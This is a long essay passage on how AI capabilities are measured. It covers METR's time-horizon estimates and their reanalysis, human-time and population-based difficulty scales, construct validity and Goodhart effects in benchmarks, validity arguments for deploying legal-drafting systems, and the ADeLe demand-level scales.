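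Both new models beat the baseline on all 12, based on the point estimates. The baseline had beaten METR's original model on 11. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and for some of them the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For most individual AIs, the evidence was too weak to show an improvement. All three models gave nearly the same curve for the strongest AIs, so we learn more from the reanalysis about the history of AI progress than about its latest point.

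### Equal multiples, unequal steps

The fitted curve f is close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were on average hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 3 minutes. METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first rise is much easier to achieve.

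To see why, suppose for illustration that each doubling of human time adds 0.1 to difficulty within the flat region and 0.6 above it. A tenfold rise in an AI's horizon is 3.3 doublings, which corresponds to a 0.33 increase in difficulty within the flat region and a 2.0 increase above it. An AI whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved from 42% to 50% on 30-minute tasks, while one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours has improved from 12% to 50% on 5-hour tasks.

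A flat region also magnifies errors. With these numbers, an error of 0.1 in an AI's estimated ability doubles or halves its estimated horizon in the flat region, but changes it by only about 12% elsewhere. The flatness may be a general fact about software work, or it may have arisen by chance from the tasks METR collected, since just 79 task families cover a range from seconds to more than a day.

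Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities (α values) from their explanatory model. The two were almost identical after a shift and a stretch, with an R² of 0.996, and METR's figures matched these abilities more closely than they matched the new horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of AI ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. None of the models uses release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth the chart shows.

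They propose five questions for anyone who wants to express ability in an outside unit such as human time:

1. Do the tasks represent real ones well enough that solving them shows the capability of interest?
2. Is one ability per AI and one difficulty per task enough, or would more numbers fit significantly better?
3. Does the unit have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and relevant to the capability, and have the evaluators measured it well?
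4. Does the unit predict how difficult tasks are for AI?
5. Does an equal difference in the unit mean an equal difference in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Their reanalysis assumes that the answer to the first three questions is yes. It finds that human time predicts difficulty well over METR's whole range but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, which is why the answer to the fifth question is no.

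The first three questions are also open to doubt. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly scored by software, and it reports that AI agents do worse on messier work. When METR enlarged the task set in January 2026, it thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepted a small change in what it was estimating (METR, 2026). Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

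Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest measured times are likely to be overestimates, since an extreme measurement is often partly luck. A rough correction for this lowered the leading AIs' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. According to METR (2026), using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, and counting them as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen the estimates.

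### Where human time predicts little

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea of a time horizon to nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition maths and science questions, but their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A two-minute job with a mouse could therefore be as hard for an AI as a two-hour programming task, so a difficulty scale in minutes would have to be specific to each domain.

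On video questions, success rates fell only slowly as videos got longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. One possible explanation was that long videos contain much irrelevant footage. METR checked this by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

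This is weaker evidence against human time than it seems, because a person who can skip ahead may not need the video's full length to answer the question. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, whereas a longer programming task usually does, and each extra step is another chance to fail. The fee for a freelance job in SWE-Lancer also did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it, although the fee should be a fair guide to an engineer's hours. METR could not explain that result.

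A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), did use human working time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues took 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations and created up to two concrete examples of each. Forty-one language models produced answers, and workers with relevant experience gave more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The models succeeded 60% of the time overall, and their success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer. Starting from 60%, the rate was about 7 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long. The slope that Mertens and colleagues obtained from METR's software data would give a fall of 26 points.

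The table puts the slopes in the same units. METR's 2025 study left a benchmark out of its main analysis if most models had slopes below 0.25, because human time is then too weak a predictor of success.

| Tasks | Fall in log-odds per doubling of human time | Odds of failure multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, average of separate curves | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| METR's software tasks, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.38 |
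| METR's cut-off | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Occupational tasks, steepest job family (personal care) | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Occupational tasks, all | 0.08 | 1.08 |

The second row is probably lower than the first because it pools weak and strong models, which flattens the curve. In half of the 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare support, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how long a task takes a human and whether a model succeeds at it.

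A shallow slope makes horizons grow misleadingly fast. On the occupational tasks, an AI can double its 50% horizon by raising its success rate on tasks of a given length by about 2 points. On METR's tasks, where the slope is 0.6, it needs a rise of about 15 points. Mertens and colleagues estimate that horizons on their tasks doubled every 2.7 months, but they prefer to report the rise in success rates, which was 8 to 10 points a year.

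Part of the flatness could come from the method. The workers reported how long each task takes, and nobody timed them. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR, which they consider implausible. Mistakes in grading would also flatten the curve. If 20% of verdicts were wrong in each direction, a true fall from 90% to 50% would look like a fall from 74% to 50%. The prompts also contained all the necessary information and limited answers to 700 words, which may remove some of what makes a week-long job hard. Even so, once occupational tasks had been written up this way, models' success rates seemed to vary little with task length.

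### Difficulty for the world's population

Besides working time, another human measure of difficulty is the share of people who succeed. This is easier to apply to questions of knowledge or reasoning that take a few seconds, but it depends on who is tested. A physics question may be easy for graduates and almost impossible for everyone else, and AI researchers often compare their systems with whoever was easy to recruit.

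Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using everyone alive as the reference group. If a fraction p of the world's population would answer an item correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

Each extra level of difficulty divides the share of people who could answer an item by a base B. If B is 10, then 10% of people could answer an item at level 1, 1% at level 2, and 0.1% at level 3.

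Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to extrapolate from existing test results. They took items from five sources, including the school tests PISA and TIMSS, the ICAR reasoning tests and a short intelligence test from UK Biobank. Each prompt describes the people who took the test, shows the item, and gives the percentage who got it right. For example, one PISA question asks for a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds answered it correctly. The model must then estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors.

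The method was tested on cases with known answers. Five language models received the success rate of one group, such as men or people from one country, and estimated the rate in the full sample. The table compares this method with using the group's own rate as the estimate.

| Test | Average error, language models | Correlation, language models | Average error, no adjustment | Correlation, no adjustment |
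|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.030–0.043 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.068 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 0.087–0.112 | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
| TIMSS | 0.121–0.164 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.129 | 0.83 |

On ICAR the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS three of the five gave larger errors than making no adjustment, and all five gave lower correlations, though the comparison is approximate because the figures without adjustment are averages over groups. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates also varied by country, averaging 0.59 in a cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in one that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues read this as a sensitivity to cultural distance that evaluators could use as a diagnostic. The variation is also a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the world, since most people live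 outside the countries where the method works best.

Even a perfect result on this check would not show that the world estimates are right. Each group was part of the full sample it had to predict, and everyone in that sample had taken the test. Going from 15-year-old students to all living people is a much larger jump, and there is no known answer to compare the estimates with. Guessing is another problem, because about 25% of people will get a four-option question right by chance. The question's level in base 10 can therefore hardly exceed 0.6, however obscure the subject.

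Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated levels with ratings from the rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. In the original scales, each extra level was supposed to cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of 10. The estimated factor was about 32 for volume (how much work an item involves), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Moving from level 2 to level 3 would therefore exclude 97% of the people who could manage level 2 for volume, but only about 21% for spatial reasoning.

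If these figures are right, a system at level 3 on both scales is exceptional on one and ordinary on the other. The figures come from straight lines fitted to at most five averages each, using only items for which that demand was the highest or tied for highest. For reasoning about other people's minds, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few difficult items. The estimates are more useful as a warning against comparing levels across scales than as conversion factors.

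### Can people and AI share a scale?

Question writers often label test questions by difficulty. GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, labels its questions as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates or suitable for experts. NIST estimated how difficult each question was for 22 language models and found that the three groups had almost the same median difficulty. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged what people find hard. In the second case, the result is weak evidence about the models.

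Other evidence supports the first explanation. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the longer GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about contest maths problems, the more their difficulty for the model differed from their difficulty for students. People also tend to find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. If a person solves 95% of the puzzles and 30% of the science questions, and a model solves 40% and 80%, the puzzles are easier than the science for the person but harder for the model, so no single set of difficulties can fit both.

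Still, human and AI difficulty are clearly related. Romero and colleagues cite earlier work on simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which models failed more often as the problems became harder for people. On METR's software tasks, which take people from seconds to many hours, the time a person needs predicts fairly well whether an AI will succeed. Human and AI difficulty agree most when the tasks are of one kind and differ enormously in size, so that the longer ones contain more steps for anyone. They agree least when the tasks are similar in size, or differ mainly in what they require, such as eyesight or specialised knowledge.

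One shared scale is therefore defensible as a coarse measure of difficulty within a domain, provided the evaluator has checked the slope there. It is a poor basis for forecasting single instances or comparing domains. A separate scale based on AI results predicts AI results better, but it can't rate a task that no system has attempted, and a manager can't use it to estimate how much human work an AI might replace.

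Nguyen and Fithian's explanatory model shows how to use both. It estimates difficulty for AI as a separate quantity, with human time as evidence. Before any AI has tried a new four-hour software task, the model estimates its difficulty as the average for four-hour tasks, with a margin for how much such tasks vary. Results then move the estimate towards the task's actual difficulty for AI. An assessor could do the same starting from a rubric level or a human success rate. But the starting estimate is less reliable the more the new task differs from the earlier tasks it is based on. For a job that involves clicking through a website, a conversion learned from software tasks could have been wrong in 2025 by the equivalent of a fiftyfold change in human time.

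## Why can the best predictor be a poor explanation?

The time a person needs for a software task predicts fairly well whether an AI will complete it, but that time doesn't cause the AI to fail. If faster programmers repeated METR's measurements, the human times would fall but the AIs' results would stay the same.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes two uses of a statistical model. An explanatory model tests whether certain factors cause an outcome. Its form comes from a theory, and the researcher needs each coefficient to be right. A predictive model estimates outcomes for new cases, and it can use any variable that correlates with the outcome and is available when the prediction is made. The barrel a wine ages in affects its quality, so it belongs in an explanatory model, but a forecast made before the harvest can't use it. A missing figure in a company's accounts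 may help predict fraud without causing it.

Researchers often assume that a model that explains well will also predict well, and vice versa. Shmueli describes a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which found only 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something. Only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing.

### Leaving out a real cause

Shmueli splits the expected squared error on a new case into three parts:

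expected squared error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Prediction error comes from noise, bias and estimation variance. Noise would remain even with a perfect model, bias comes from using the wrong model, and estimation variance comes from fitting a model to a limited sample. An explanatory modeller tries to remove the bias, while a predictive modeller tries to minimise the total error and may accept some bias to do so.

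Suppose the minutes an AI agent spends on a programming task depend on the size of the program and, very slightly, on the number of outside libraries it uses. The two are independent, and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean. Each standard deviation of libraries adds 0.2 minutes, and the noise has a variance of 9. A model that ignores libraries is false, and its squared bias averages 0.2² = 0.04. If the model includes libraries, their effect has to be estimated from n tasks, which adds a variance of about 9/n. With 100 tasks that is 0.09, so the false model predicts better. It continues to predict better until n reaches 225, where 9/n falls to 0.04.

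A difference of 0.05 is tiny compared with noise of 9, but such differences add up. With twenty independent causes of this size and 100 tasks, leaving them all out adds 0.8 to the prediction error, while estimating them all adds at least 1.8. Simpler models also tend to predict better when the predictors are strongly correlated with each other. Estimation variance is probably also why METR's time-horizon model forecast better with one slope for all the AIs than with a separate slope for each.

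The false model would mislead a developer considering cutting the number of libraries, because it implies that this would have no effect. The true model wouldn't be much help either with only 100 tasks. Its estimate would have a standard error of 0.3, so about a quarter of samples would wrongly indicate that libraries save time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,760 tasks, nearly eight times as many as it takes before including the number of libraries improves the predictions.

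### When a surface feature stops working

More data would eventually fix the false model above, but it doesn't help an assessor that relies on the wrong feature. Imagine a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, in which 90% of the easy ones are multiple-choice and 90% of the hard ones need a written answer. A system solves 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of format. An assessor that uses only the format will learn to predict a success rate of 0.84 for multiple-choice questions and 0.36 for written ones. A second assessor uses a rater's labels of each question as easy or hard, which are correct 80% of the time.

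| Assessor's information | Brier score, original benchmark | Brier score, new benchmark where format and difficulty are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.182 | 0.298 |
| Rater's judgement | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| System's average only | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Lower scores are better. The assessor that uses format would do better on any test of held-out questions from the original benchmark, and a larger test would only make that result look more certain. On the new benchmark, the same assessor does worse than one that ignores the question. An evaluator could have found the problem by rewriting some questions in the other format and checking whether the system's results changed.

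The best predictors of difficulty on real benchmarks can also fail to explain why questions are hard. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) estimated the difficulty of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the results of 1,000 open models. A question's subject accounted for 13.5% of the variance in difficulty. Nine measures of its wording and structure, such as the rarity of its words and the depth of reasoning it seems to require, accounted for only 3.3%. The subject label predicts difficulty better, but a developer can't use it to work out what to fix.

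The structural measures look more like causes, but their relation to difficulty varied by subject. In science and mathematics, questions with a higher share of named entities (such as people, places and quantities) were harder, but other subjects showed no such relation. Paquin and Jain suggest that entities add constraints to a scientific problem but act as memory cues elsewhere. Their data show only a correlation. A direct test would add or remove entities while keeping the rest of the problem the same.

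### What a score measures

Psychologists have faced these problems too. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes two ways to defend a test. Criterion validity is how well the score predicts an outcome the tester cares about, called the criterion. An employer who asks applicants to manipulate blocks doesn't need to care about their skill with blocks, as long as the scores predict who will do the job well. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of some attribute, such as anxiety, when no single outcome is an adequate criterion.

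"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. The psychologist then needs other evidence, such as a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and almost no correlation with career aims. This extra evidence matters to a counsellor, who often has to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has measured the correlation.

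The criterion an assessor predicts can also be faulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in a benchmark. An assessor could predict all of those passes and still be useless to an airline.

In 1983 the psychologist Embretson, who then published as Whitely, divided construct validity into two parts, both of which *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* describes. Nomothetic span concerns what else the scores correlate with. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve the items. To study it, researchers vary the elements of an item and check whether its difficulty changes as their theory predicts. For number series, a theory with invented weights might be

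difficulty = 0.5 × (number of rules) + 0.8 × (1 if two series alternate, otherwise 0)

If the theory holds, a test designer can predict how hard a series will be before anyone attempts it, and can say how to make it easier. A long list of correlations with other tests would not make this possible.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. If scores on a reasoning test differed because some people had memorised answers, the test would not be valid, even if it predicted success at work well.

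In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) thinks this is too much to ask of research on language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have "reasoning" as an internal attribute, and researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, which defines an attribute by its expected relations to particular tasks and to other attributes. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have relations precise enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give the same people many different tests, but it is easy to run more tests on one language model.

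Even so, the right pattern of correlations can mislead. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a study by Jung and others that gave language models questionnaires designed for people. The scores were related much as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But the models' ranking by score did not match their ranking by behaviour on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

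Evaluators can often answer "what if" questions without settling this dispute. If they change only one property of a question and the success rate falls, they have learned something about what causes failure, whether or not the model has an inner attribute called reasoning.

### Consistent items can make a worse test

A reliable test gives similar results when repeated with similar items. Choosing items that people tend to pass or fail together can make a test more reliable. In 1954 the psychologist Loevinger pointed out that this can also reduce validity, and called the problem the attenuation paradox. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) quotes an earlier description of the extreme case. If all the items are equally difficult and correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. The test would give the same result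 every time but couldn't distinguish a good student from an outstanding one.

The table shows the effect for 100 items, each passed by half the test takers. The calculation assumes that ability is normally distributed and that the chance of passing an item rises with ability along a cumulative normal curve.

| Correlation between items | Reliability | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|---|
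| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

As test items correlate more strongly with each other, the test's reliability keeps rising, but its correlation with ability peaks and then falls. Tucker (1946), in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*, found that for a test of this length the peak comes when the items correlate at less than 0.3.

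Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient exaggerates the paradox, and that people had greatly overestimated how often it occurs in real tests. A better coefficient doesn't remove the paradox, but Lord argued that the basic question is how well a test discriminates for a particular decision. The test in the last row is ideal for an examiner who only wants to know which students are above average, because it separates them perfectly from the rest.

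An assessor could also predict results on that test very easily, since one graded answer would reveal all the others. Accurate forecasts of a benchmark's results can therefore be a sign that its items are redundant. Agreement between judges can be misread in a similar way. Some benchmarks test customer-service agents on users simulated by a language model, and Caban cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. Judges could agree perfectly on how to score such conversations even if real customers wouldn't behave like the simulated ones.

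### From a benchmark score to a lawyer's memo

Buyers of AI systems rarely care about a benchmark for its own sake. The educational-measurement theorist Kane treats validity as a chain of inferences. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises this chain in four steps. An evaluator scores a performance, generalises from the score to similar tasks, extrapolates to real work, and uses the result to make a decision. Each step needs its own evidence. Nguyen and Fithian's five questions about human time form such an argument for a single scale.

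Reynolds argued in July 2026 that a conclusion can be unsupported even when there is evidence for every step, because the steps may not connect. For example, one study might find that a language model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant documents, and another that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool that finds its own documents. A vendor might multiply these figures and claim that 89% of the final memos will be sound. But if the tool also misses a crucial case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, at least a fifth of the memos will be defective. Both studies' results would be correct, but the first didn't test the search for documents, and the second counted only invented citations.

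Reynolds proposes that evaluators describe the end of each step and the start of the next by five properties: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differ, the evaluator needs further evidence to join the steps. Even when all five match, the combined forecast can fail because some other factor affects both steps. The invented figures below show how this could happen with equal numbers of drafts from two systems.

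| System | Drafts with a defect | Defects that reviewers catch | Forecast using the average catch rate | Actual defects after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Low benchmark score | 40% | 100% | 4% | 0% |

Reviewers catch 45 of every 50 defects, or 90% overall. Applying that average to both systems makes the higher-scoring one look four times safer, even though it is the only one whose defects reach clients. This could happen if the higher-scoring system's defects are subtle omissions and the other's are obvious inventions. To combine the two studies correctly, an evaluator needs each system's catch rate.

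Reynolds gives a longer example with made-up results. An Ontario law firm wants to use an AI system to draft memos on two kinds of employment question, with a lawyer checking each memo line by line. For each kind, the firm will accept the system if the 95% upper limit on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and no unresolvable citation remains after the check. The firm tests 200 requests of each kind.

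| Step in the argument | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From benchmark questions to similar questions | The developer's own tests | Depends on how good those tests are |
| From benchmark score to defects in the firm's drafts | One system tested | Unknown |
| From drafts to final memos on termination clauses | 1 of 200 defective, upper limit 2.35% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 defective, upper limit 3.11% | Unresolved |
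| From drafts to final memos on notice periods | 18 of 200 defective | Rejected |
| From the current version to a later one | None | Unknown |

In the second row, the firm has good evidence about its own memos, but this doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts their quality. The system has the same benchmark score for all 400 requests, so the score can't explain why some memos are defective and others aren't. Testing the benchmark's predictions would require several systems with different scores. The firm can use the local study instead of the benchmark to approve memos on termination clauses, without deciding whether the system has a general legal reasoning ability.

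A critic could say that Kane already covers all this, since Kane's method requires evidence for every assumption. Reynolds largely agrees, and offers the comparison of properties as a practical procedure for when different organisations ran the studies. That seems a fair description of its value. An evaluator who follows the procedure will find a mismatch in the outcome or the population, but will miss a hidden factor, such as the kind of mistake each system makes, unless someone thinks to look for it.

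Developers can also discard details that later studies need. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically changed by only 0.7 percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. The score on an individual question typically changed by 6.8 points. A firm whose requests contain a lot of irrelevant text could not have learned from the averages how much the results on individual questions changed.

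### When developers train towards the score

Developers can raise benchmark scores without improving the ability that made the scores useful. The scores then stop indicating that ability, just as a thermometer stops showing how warm a room is when someone holds it in their hand.

Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a system's ability and its skill at that particular test, and only ability matters in deployment. If ability has a variance of 1 across systems and test-specific skill has a variance of 0.25, the score's correlation with ability is 1/√1.25 = 0.89. Then developers train for the test, some much harder than others, and the variance of test-specific skill rises to 4. The correlation falls to 1/√5 = 0.45. If every system had gained the same amount of test-specific skill, the correlation would have stayed at 0.89, but forecasts of deployment performance from the score would now be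 too high for every system. Training that raises the score by improving ability doesn't cause these problems.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that a benchmark can also change what people want to measure, which Goodhart's law assumes is fixed. When a benchmark becomes the standard sign of progress, researchers may start to define the ability by what the benchmark tests. For example, if every test of learning used a fixed set of tasks, they might stop counting the ability to adapt after deployment as part of learning. The paper supports this by analysing one research proposal, which isn't enough to show how common the problem is. An evaluator can guard against it by also measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on the benchmark, such as the number of defective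 memos that reach clients.

An assessor trained on benchmark results might keep forecasting those results accurately while developers train towards the test, because its own scores don't depend on how systems perform in deployment. Understanding why a system succeeds doesn't prevent such training, but it does help an evaluator decide which features to vary in new questions. If a system succeeds because it can follow a legal argument, for example, it should still succeed when the names, dates and answer format change.

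### When prediction is enough

*When are Purely Predictive Models Best?* (Northcott, 2017) defends prediction without explanation. Before the 2012 US presidential election, several forecasters who combined opinion polls correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and predicted Barack Obama's share of the national vote to within a few tenths of a percentage point. The polling companies had already adjusted their samples for factors such as age and sex, and the forecasters gave some polls more weight than others, but none of this required a theory of why people vote as they do. The best models that political scientists built from general causes, such as economic growth, had average errors of 2 to 3 percentage points. Even among these, the model given by far the most weight relied partly on a poll of the president's approval rating.

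The comparison somewhat favours the poll-based forecasts, because they date from just before the election. But Northcott's main argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If a causal theory can't predict what happens, there is no reason to believe its explanations, so a researcher who gives up accuracy for theory may end up with neither accuracy nor a credible explanation. Northcott accepts that purely predictive models don't explain their own success and are hard to apply to new or hypothetical cases, such as how people would have voted if unemployment had been higher.

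Many uses of assessors resemble election forecasting. A router chooses between the same few models every day, for requests much like yesterday's, and each mistake does little harm. An operator who grades 200 answers a day will almost certainly notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% within a day or two. Requiring the router to explain its forecasts would be wasteful, and harmful if an explainable router were less accurate. The same applies when an operator uses an assessor to refuse the requests most likely to fail or to decide which answers a person should check, provided that new requests continue to resemble old ones.

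The argument for requiring an explanation is strongest when past results can't answer the question. A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know what would happen after a change nobody has made yet. A hospital that moves a system from one ward to another is in the position of Cronbach and Meehl's counsellor. Past results can also miss rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, grading 200 answers gives only a 2% chance of seeing one, and patients may have been harmed by the time the record is long enough to show the failure. A regulator who approves a system for several years also has to consider updates and uses that don't exist yet.

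But a plausible story about mechanisms is not enough for any of these decisions. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate and recommends that researchers report both. Ptolemy's model, in which the sun circles the earth, was useful to navigators long after astronomers had rejected it. Kalaitzidis, who wants evaluators to test for mechanisms, accepts that the case for such tests would fail if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well. An explanation should therefore predict what happens when someone changes the question or the setting. Researchers have begun to test assessors based on demand levels in this way by trying them on unfamiliar benchmarks.

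## Can one set of scales both explain failures and predict them?

Suppose an AI agent in a simulated arena has to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls, and it fails. It may lack object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight), it may have lost track of which wall to go to, or it may be unable to steer around the wall. A single failure doesn't show which. But if the agent succeeds at other tasks that require difficult navigation or a good memory, it most likely lacks object permanence and will probably fail at new tasks that hide the reward.

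Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. It uses a measurement layout, a network of equations that links a task's features and a system's abilities to the chance of success. In a simple layout, an agent's chance of reaching a reward depends on its navigation ability minus the reward's distance, and its chance of seeing the reward depends on its visual ability minus a measure of how small the reward is. The layout multiplies the two chances because the agent must do both to succeed. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is 0.18. Software estimates the abilities that best account for a record of successes and failures, then uses them to forecast performance on new tasks.

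They fitted this layout to 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics contest, using 69 tasks, and held some tasks back for testing. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, its forecasts had lower Brier scores than forecasts based on each agent's average.

Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses, and another team tried to infer these from the agents' results on object-permanence tasks. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent. But it missed the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. Another agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups. The layout had no variable for the type of task, so the team wrongly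 inferred that this agent lacked object permanence and struggled with platforms. A layout can identify only the causes its builder included, and each new domain needs a new layout from someone who knows that domain well.

### Eighteen scales for any question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) replaces custom layouts with one set of scales for any written question. The researchers call the method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Eleven of its 18 scales cover cognitive demands, such as attention, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.

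The other two scales cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or web pages. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete the question. Ten simple additions marked as a single question have a higher volume than one addition, but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

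Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example questions per level. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the rubric and the question, reasons step by step and assigns the question a level. For example, one question about a 58-year-old man has level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for everyday knowledge.

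The researchers started with 21,996 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They removed those that GPT-4o rated as very ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the benchmark, and those on which two grading models disagreed. This left 16,108 instances with 289,944 ratings. Cleaning the data reduces noise, but users of a deployed system also send ambiguous requests, so forecasts in practice may be less accurate than the study's. They tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, ranging from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to o1, which answered 84%.

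To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 instances, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each one. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a consensus. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than random ratings, the researchers' agreement with each other averaged 0.83 before the discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, which by the usual formula corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 levels. People outside the project might agree less.

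### From success rates to an ability

The question about the 58-year-old man has level 2 for identifying relevant information and level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, and a system that fails it is more likely to lack the knowledge. The researchers therefore count an instance towards a scale only if no other demand has a higher level, which they call taking a dominant slice. This question counts only towards applied sciences, at level 5. A question with level 2 for identifying relevant information and 0 or 1 for everything else counts towards that scale at level 2.

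This gives each system up to five success rates per scale, one for each level from 1 to 5. The researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve through them, giving most levels equal weight regardless of how many instances they contain. They add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For knowledge of natural sciences, the slice contains about 3,785 instances, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct solved 62% of them. Repeating the 699 instances at level 5 another 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%. But its success rate at each level would stay the same, so neither the curve nor the ability score of 4.3 would change.

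In practice the researchers report the area under the curve, which is close to the 50% point only when the curve is steep. If a curve crosses 50% at level a and has slope b, the area is

ln(1 + exp(ab)) / b

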